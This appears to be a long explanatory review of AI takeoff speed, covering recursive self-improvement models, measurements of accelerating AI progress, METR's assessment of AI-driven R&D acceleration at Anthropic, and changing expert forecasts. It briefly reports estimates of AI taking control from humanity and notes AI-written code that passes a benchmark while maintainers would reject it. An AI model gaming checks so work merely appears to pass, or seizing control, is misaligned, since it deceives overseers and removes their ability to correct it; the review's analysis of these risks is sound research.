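If software alone can't keep the loop going, AI might still speed up its own development by improving hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through software alone, one that also includes chip design, and a "full-stack" loop that includes the factories as well. It judges that the first two are more likely than not to accelerate after full automation, and that the full-stack loop is very likely to accelerate eventually.

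Including factories in the feedback loop makes acceleration more likely because more of the inputs can grow. A software loop has to get every gain from the same chips, while a full-stack loop can build more chips and so run more experiments. But the full-stack loop is slower. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it might take decades to design a successor to the light-based process that makes today's most advanced chips, compared with months to find a better way of training a model.

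Another route is through money, as a company with a better AI earns more or attracts more investment and uses it to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is clearly already happening at individual companies. One company can grow this way by outbidding its rivals, but the industry can't buy more chips than the factories produce.

A software loop could therefore turn steady progress into a fast takeoff inside a few data centres, while a full-stack loop would look more like the gradual takeoff Christiano expects.

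### Is the loop strong enough now?

Forethought's models begin when AI has automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could already sustain itself in 2026, with people still doing much of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On their figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points.

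One more point therefore takes roughly 15% more software efficiency and, because they set r at 1, about 15% more research. The loop sustains itself only if an AI that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain has been around 9% per point since companies began using coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own.

At 9%, feedback still speeds up progress. Suppose new chips and staff raise the index by 10 points. The better AI then adds about 6 more, those add 3.6, and so on, until the total gain reaches about 25 points. Each round is smaller than the last, so progress fades unless people keep adding chips and staff. Above 15%, the rounds would grow instead.

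The conclusion depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, which the loop has already passed. If research input has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, r falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises above 20%. Input may well have grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

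The 9% is also uncertain because it rests on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast may not produce twice as much research. In a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has been rising, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later.

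Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, compared with about 1.7 times on the figures of Cunningham and colleagues. If Naam is right, 10 points of outside progress would lead to a total of only about 11 to 12.5 points.

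Naam puts much weight on how AI performs on real research. On internal OpenAI research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could complete with 80% success would take a person roughly 15 minutes, whereas benchmark results suggested a limit of about four hours for a similar model. Naam accepts that the tasks aren't directly comparable. He also expects diminishing returns to prevent a runaway loop unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

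OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its AI couldn't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about how strong the loop is, because an AI that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make its user much more productive. Even if the loop is weak while people have to correct every mistake, it could strengthen quickly once the AI no longer needs those corrections.

### More tasks or cheaper work?

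Most of these models treat AI labour as a single quantity, so in them enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace an excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

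In Tadepalli's model, a fast takeoff requires both AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the overall pace. How tight that limit is depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If people are still needed for 5% of the tasks, the limit is 20 times the human pace when every task is needed in a fixed proportion, but more than 2,000 times with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses.

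If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared among them. If a company employs 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, automating every task at most doubles its research effort. With a fixed number of chips, the company can increase the number of AI systems doing research only if they become more efficient.

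Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is close to 1 because software has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have been growing by a factor of about 2.4. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws.

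He warns that the draws only reflect how much the published estimates disagree, so the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every few months. He makes the bold assumption that the work of AI research is spread across long and short tasks in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If real research contains more very long projects, or short tasks that are unusually hard for AI, automation will go more slowly.

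His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't settle the question on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates differed. Even if both of his conditions hold, a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the explosion.

#### Rapid progress in only some skills

A loop may also speed up some kinds of progress and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its answers easily, such as making existing code run faster. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, even perfecting that one at most doubles overall efficiency. They call the resulting burst a "growth spurt" because it stops once the other process accounts for nearly all the cost.

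For the same reason, AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superhuman at law, management or biology. The software loop would then run quickly without producing superintelligence in the broad sense. Whether takeoff produces it depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to work whose results are slow or hard to check.

### Research taste in the AI 2027 forecast

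In the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimate that AI would take about a year to go from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach the next one, then divide by how much AI speeds up research at that point. A step that would take people 20 years takes less than ten months if research goes 25 times as fast, but four years if a shortage of experiments limits the speed-up to five times.

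The AI 2027 forecast depends on two quantities that nobody has observed: how long humans alone would take to reach superintelligence, and how fast future AI systems would do research. Tadepalli's model can't be used to test the forecast, because it counts an AI that surpasses the best human at a task only as a gain in efficiency. As he notes, the forecast relies heavily on superhuman "research taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing.

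Better taste would partly answer the objection about computing power. If human researchers find something useful in one experiment out of ten and AI does so in five, the same chips produce five times as many useful results. But the success rate can't exceed ten out of ten, so any further improvement would have to come from ideas that are each worth more. Historical data on human research provide little evidence of how far AI could go in that direction.

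### How long does each round take?

In the simple loop, improvements take effect immediately. Real improvements take time because people or AI must design, train, test and deploy each new system. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can last three months or more. In the table's fastest case, software would be doubling about every three months after only two doublings. To go faster than that, developers would need shorter training runs or improvements that don't require a new run. More efficient methods can shorten the next run, and companies can keep improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much either could speed up progress.

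*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains become. The paper presents this as a correction to models like the simple software loop, in which any acceleration that continues forever reaches infinity in a finite time.

The correction removes the infinity, but takeoff can still be fast. If every round takes three months and successive rounds bring twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold gains, AI improves about a thousandfold in a year.

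The paper describes a likely course in which growth first speeds up as machines replace people in each round. Growth then settles at a much faster but constant rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the possible improvements run out. This course could look the same as a true explosion for quite a while.

Whether the feedback keeps strengthening or levels off may hardly matter to people trying to keep control of AI. If it made research ten times faster and then stopped strengthening, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

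## Is AI progress already speeding up?

On most measures that cover several years, AI has been improving faster since about 2024. Progress at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, seems to have sped up again since late 2025. A new kind of model probably explains much of the first acceleration. AI's help with research may explain much of the second, which makes the second more relevant to takeoff.

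### How long a task can AI finish?

Models soon get nearly full marks on most tests, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's "time horizon" avoids this problem by rating every task on how long a skilled person takes to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 single steps in software work that take people one to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

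A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a person four hours. It may finish them in minutes, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of other kinds.

The horizon is also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Even 80% is low for an AI running a research project alone. If a project has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes all ten about 11% of the time unless someone catches its mistakes.

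In the original data, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Among models released since 2024, they have doubled about every three to four months, which is at least eightfold growth a year.

The measure gets less precise as models improve, because the tests contain few very long tasks. For Opus 4.5, the statistical upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. A few months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If a fast takeoff began, the existing tasks would soon be too short to test the models, and researchers would have to build and time much longer ones before they could measure the takeoff.

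### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Easy tests distinguish between weaker models and hard tests between stronger ones, so a single scale can cover several years of models.

Indexes of this kind estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version Epoch used for mathematics, the chance of a correct answer depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5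 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, released about fourteen months later, gets 150.

A straight line on this scale already represents very fast growth in the inputs to AI. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, gaining 15 points takes about ten times as much effective compute. A developer that went from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30 would be increasing its effective compute a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold.

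Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, a much smaller change than the drop to three or four. Whether progress appears to be speeding up depends a good deal on which models one includes and when one allows the growth rate to change.

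### Epoch's comparison of growth curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for the same change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. Another used two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models.

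A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it predicts badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the early data only and checked its predictions against later AI models. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. Epoch mainly compared the average errors over the next six months, and also checked whether leaving out a few observations changed which curve ranked first.

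It repeated the exercise with the data prepared in four ways. Companies that release models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so one version used only models that set a new record, and another drew a line between successive records.

Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The two separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving roughly two to three times as fast. But several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

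This uncertainty matters a great deal for takeoff. The table compares two imaginary indexes that gain about the same number of points over four years. The first gains 10 points a year for two years, then 20 a year for the next two. The second gains 10 points in the first year, and its yearly gain grows by 28% each year after that.

| Total gain after | One change of pace | Pace rising 28% a year |
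|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 |
| 2 years | 20 | 23 |
| 3 years | 40 | 39 |
| 4 years | 60 | 60 |
| 8 years | 140 | 222 |

The paths for a single improvement in method and for a continuing acceleration stay within 3 points of each other during the first four years. Epoch's confidence interval for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide, so four years of data like these might not be enough to tell the two apart.

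The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Companies haven't aimed their training at such restricted conditions, which may be the reason. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can use those checks as rewards in training. Progress may have been slower where good work is harder to recognise.

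This acceleration began before AI could do much AI research, which suggests that it mostly came from human researchers finding a better way to train and use models. If so, it is evidence that one new method can change the pace of the whole field, but it is little evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Outside researchers normally see only the models that companies release. The nonprofit METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

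The investigators interviewed about fifteen staff members and saw figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents and training efficiency. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

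The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period. That period began in March 2024, close to the start of the acceleration that Epoch found, so most of this speed-up came on top of the earlier one.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
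| The same estimate under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure for its own models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3–3) |

Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says he thinks these internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, which someone looking only at public models could still argue for.

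The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to explain. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. A low starting rate can exaggerate an acceleration. If Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, its pace has risen 1.9-fold. But if it would have gained 13.6 points a year had it not, for example, been late to adopt a method its rivals already used, the rise from that rate to 19 is only 1.4-fold.

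### How METR separated the causes

METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress didn't come from buying chips at a faster rate, because the company's training compute was growing no faster than before. The remaining possible explanations were changes in staff, data and methods, and help from AI.

METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times its earlier level.

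The 80% figure is a judgement with substantial uncertainty, because nobody could observe how Anthropic would have done with the same people and chips but no AI assistants. METR instead ruled out one cause, looked at when the others changed, and compared the result with what staff told it.

Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trials of software developers were missing many of the tasks on which AI would help most, because the developers expected so much from AI that they increasingly chose which work to include. The trials therefore probably underestimated how much AI helped them.

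### Why do staff report much larger gains?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate for an earlier model was four times as productive, which The Decoder reports Anthropic thought was somewhat high.

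METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain more strictly. The AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

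Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, progress might only be twice as fast. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, with equal weights and σ at 0.5, making labour 12 times as productive raises research effort only about 1.8-fold if the chips for experiments stay the same. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why a laboratory's staff can feel that their work has been transformed while its models improve much less dramatically.

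AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that, at the median, respondents thought AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. For example, someone may use AI to make ten charts that weren't worth making by hand. Each may be useful but worth less than the work that person would otherwise have done.

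### Code and the automation of research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures that don't rely on people's memories. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as before coding agents. The company says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

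Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, which is common in economics, output is proportional to the cube root of an input with a weight of one third. If coding has that weight in research, eight times as much code doubles the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this argument, which assumes that the new code is as concise and as good as the old.

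That assumption is open to doubt. METR's *Notes* summarise a test in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known coding benchmark. A program can pass an automatic test by giving the right output, even if no one would want to maintain it.

Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research AI directs. In September 2026 it said that Claude was "leading" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised Claude, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Rapid growth in this share would matter for takeoff if the remaining tasks are similar to the ones Claude already leads. If they are the hardest ones, progress towards full automation could slow sharply.

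### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden material. But METR acknowledged that even its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether they would have weighed it differently.

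Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about a very important question.

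The study still improved on what Anthropic had told the public. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

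AECI has weaknesses that better access wouldn't fix. It covers tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train on. If models have improved less at choosing research questions or managing people, a doubling on AECI overstates the broader change. The true acceleration could also be larger than METR's estimate. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AECI had sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing.

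### Agents, firms and world output

Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping them rather than working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. This fits OpenAI's internal tests, in which models could reliably do only short research tasks without help.

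This limits how fast the loop can run today, but a large speed-up doesn't require full autonomy. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Outside the laboratories, the gains look smaller. The technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Technical workers are probably among the heaviest users of AI, so the average firm has presumably gained less. Faster individual work also doesn't raise a firm's output much until the firm changes who does what and works out which results it can trust.

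An acceleration might affect market prices before it affects output. If algorithms improve quickly, each chip can do more valuable work, so companies should be willing to pay more to rent one. In spring 2026, Todd thought the price of computing power might be rising for this reason. He judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The price could also rise because more people want to use existing models.

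World output is growing at roughly 3% a year, far below the about 19% needed to double in four years, so by Christiano's definition neither a slow nor a fast takeoff has visibly begun. But even in a gradual takeoff, growth in total output would speed up noticeably only late in the process. In a simple model where AI output triples every year and eventually matches human output, AI adds less than one percentage point to annual growth five years before the match. Economists could easily mistake that for an ordinary good year. The absence of a boom is therefore decent evidence that AI won't replace most workers within a year or two, but weak evidence about what is happening in AI research.

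### Why a doubling may not continue

AI can double the pace of progress without being able to sustain an acceleration. The table shows how the pace depends on the strength of the feedback, measured by how many further points each point gained on a capability index leads to in the next round. If that number is below 1, progress would still fade without new chips, staff and human ideas.

| Further gain from each point | Pace compared with no feedback |
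|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If the feedback stays at 0.5, the pace stays at 2, so Anthropic's doubling might be the whole effect of AI assistants on a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate amounts to feedback of 0.6, which is also too weak to sustain itself.

But as the feedback approaches 1, the pace becomes much more sensitive to it. Raising the feedback from 0 to 0.5 doubles the pace, while the slightly smaller step from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by another five. A laboratory that had just measured a doubling could therefore be closer to runaway acceleration than it would seem from the doubling alone.

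One year of data can't show whether the feedback is getting stronger. Several more measurements could, especially if researchers compared the pace of progress with the amount of computing power and the share of research that AI does. A steady pace of about twice the old rate would suggest that the effect has levelled off. A rise to three or four times the old rate, while chips and staff grew as before, would be much stronger evidence that the feedback is strengthening.

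METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

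## Who now expects a fast takeoff, and who does not?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, said that superintelligence might be only a year away. In the same month the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecast back to 2027. Other researchers who follow AI just as closely still expect change to take decades. These are the views of individuals and small groups. The surveys cover more people, but they are older, and their questions are often about when AI will reach some level, not how quickly it will improve afterwards.

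### Christiano's new estimates

On 9 November, at the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, Christiano said there was a high risk that AI would take control from humanity within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

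These are personal judgements. Christiano told his audience that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base a number on. His estimates have moved quickly. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His probability that AI progress would accelerate in a sustained way rose from 50% to about two thirds over the two months before his second lecture.

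Zvi quotes Christiano as naming two large updates to his views: METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research. Christiano said that AI's advances in mathematics in October exceeded those of the previous decade, and BetaKit reports that he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing much more in automating it. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and around 40% by November.

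The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can make rapid progress on hard technical work, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. A new theorem doesn't usually help to build the next AI, and checking a formal proof by computer takes far fewer resources than testing a new training method. METR's report is more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### Has he given up on gradual takeoff?

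Christiano has shortened his timelines. In Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano estimated 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now says his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting slower progress.

It is less clear that he has changed his mind about takeoff speed. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, and superintelligence in 2027 could still meet that definition. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, when the economy is still growing at 3% a year. The takeoff would be slow if the economy then grew by about 25% in each of the next three years, or about 37% in each of the next two, and only after that doubled in a year. Construction times, regulation and shortages of materials might well hold growth to such rates. If they don't, and output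 doubles in 2028 or 2029 after only a modest acceleration, the takeoff is fast.

Christiano originally expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would transform the economy first. But in this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the economic acceleration comes afterwards. The takeoff might count as slow by his definition, but people wouldn't get the years of economic warning that made a slow takeoff seem safer.

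His expectations for what will happen inside the laboratories have changed much less. In 2021 he described to Yudkowsky a gradual scenario in which an explosion comes about a year after research speed first doubles. METR has now reported something close to a first doubling, so a forecast of superintelligence within a year is consistent with that scenario.

He gave fast takeoff about a 30% chance even when he was arguing against it. His new figure of one in three is close to that, but it covers only the next year, and he says that much of the risk lies further out. His overall probability of a fast takeoff has therefore probably risen. He still expects continuous progress, with no secret breakthrough, but he now thinks it may be too fast for the rest of the economy to keep up.

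### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions since it published AI 2027. It uses two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

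AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made the first large revision, putting the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027 had. This was largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, after METR revised its time horizons and new models did well on them.

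| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, though Kokotajlo's own median for AGI has slipped to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding moves back by about 3–5 years |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
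| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down |

For the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method subtracts 1 from the speed-up, measures how long the remainder takes to double, and extends the trend until AI could replace the engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, for example, the remainder is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and engineers work five times as fast. The method avoids guessing what time horizon an automated coder would need, but it depends on engineers knowing how much AI helps them.

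The November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), goes further, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasters delayed their dates when the evidence pointed that way, which is a reason to take them seriously when they bring the dates forward. But their forecasts have moved by years in response to a few months of data, so 2027 is not a precise estimate.

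### How much of this rests on METR?

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their change. They calculate from its figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

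The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because that ruled out many of the futures with the steepest growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

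The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use information from Anthropic. One extrapolates from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity, and another from the company's ratings of how much research Claude leads. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

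The estimated speedup also varies a lot across METR's plausible range. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.2 at the low end of that range and 2.1 at the high end. The low figure matches the one Lifland and colleagues assumed for May, so almost nothing would have changed since then. They also warn that they wrote quickly and couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had been wrong.

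Some of the public alarm comes from people who know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given one of the starkest warnings, is married to Christiano. They may both be right, but their statements aren't independent evidence. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Mother Jones also reports that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

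Zvi is alarmed too, but less confident about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks METR's report mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so it shouldn't have changed people's minds as much as it did.

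### A cautious paper with prominent authors

Chan and colleagues published their paper on automated AI research in September 2026, before METR's report came out, so it didn't depend on that report. Chan's co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The group defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less. They conclude that one is possible but don't give a probability.

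They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. By extending METR's time-horizon trend, they calculate that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects that last several months. They think that in September AI's help with research was still too small for an explosion, but was probably getting close.

They acknowledge that their evidence for what happens next is weaker. They rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of software returns, whose 90% intervals extend well below 1 in two of three fields. The estimates may also be too high because computing power was growing quickly at the time.

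Data could be another limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can get around this by attempting problems and learning from their successes. AI research often allows similar quick tests, but in biology an AI might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI research could therefore see an explosion of progress that doesn't immediately spread to other sciences.

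Chan and colleagues also accept that AI could be superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, and that even general superintelligence might not speed up technology much at first. Their agreement is important because their backgrounds differ so much, but they only had to agree that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to prepare for. Some of them go further individually. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human involvement.

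Clark's figure is about when AI research becomes fully automated, and someone who expects that to happen later can still predict a fast takeoff. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that he expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He thinks AI that beats every human at any job will probably follow within a year, though his median date for it is around 2033. The medians are more than a year apart because in a minority of possible futures such AI takes much longer to arrive.

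### The case for slower change

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the sceptics who engage most directly with the software loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve its own software enough to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

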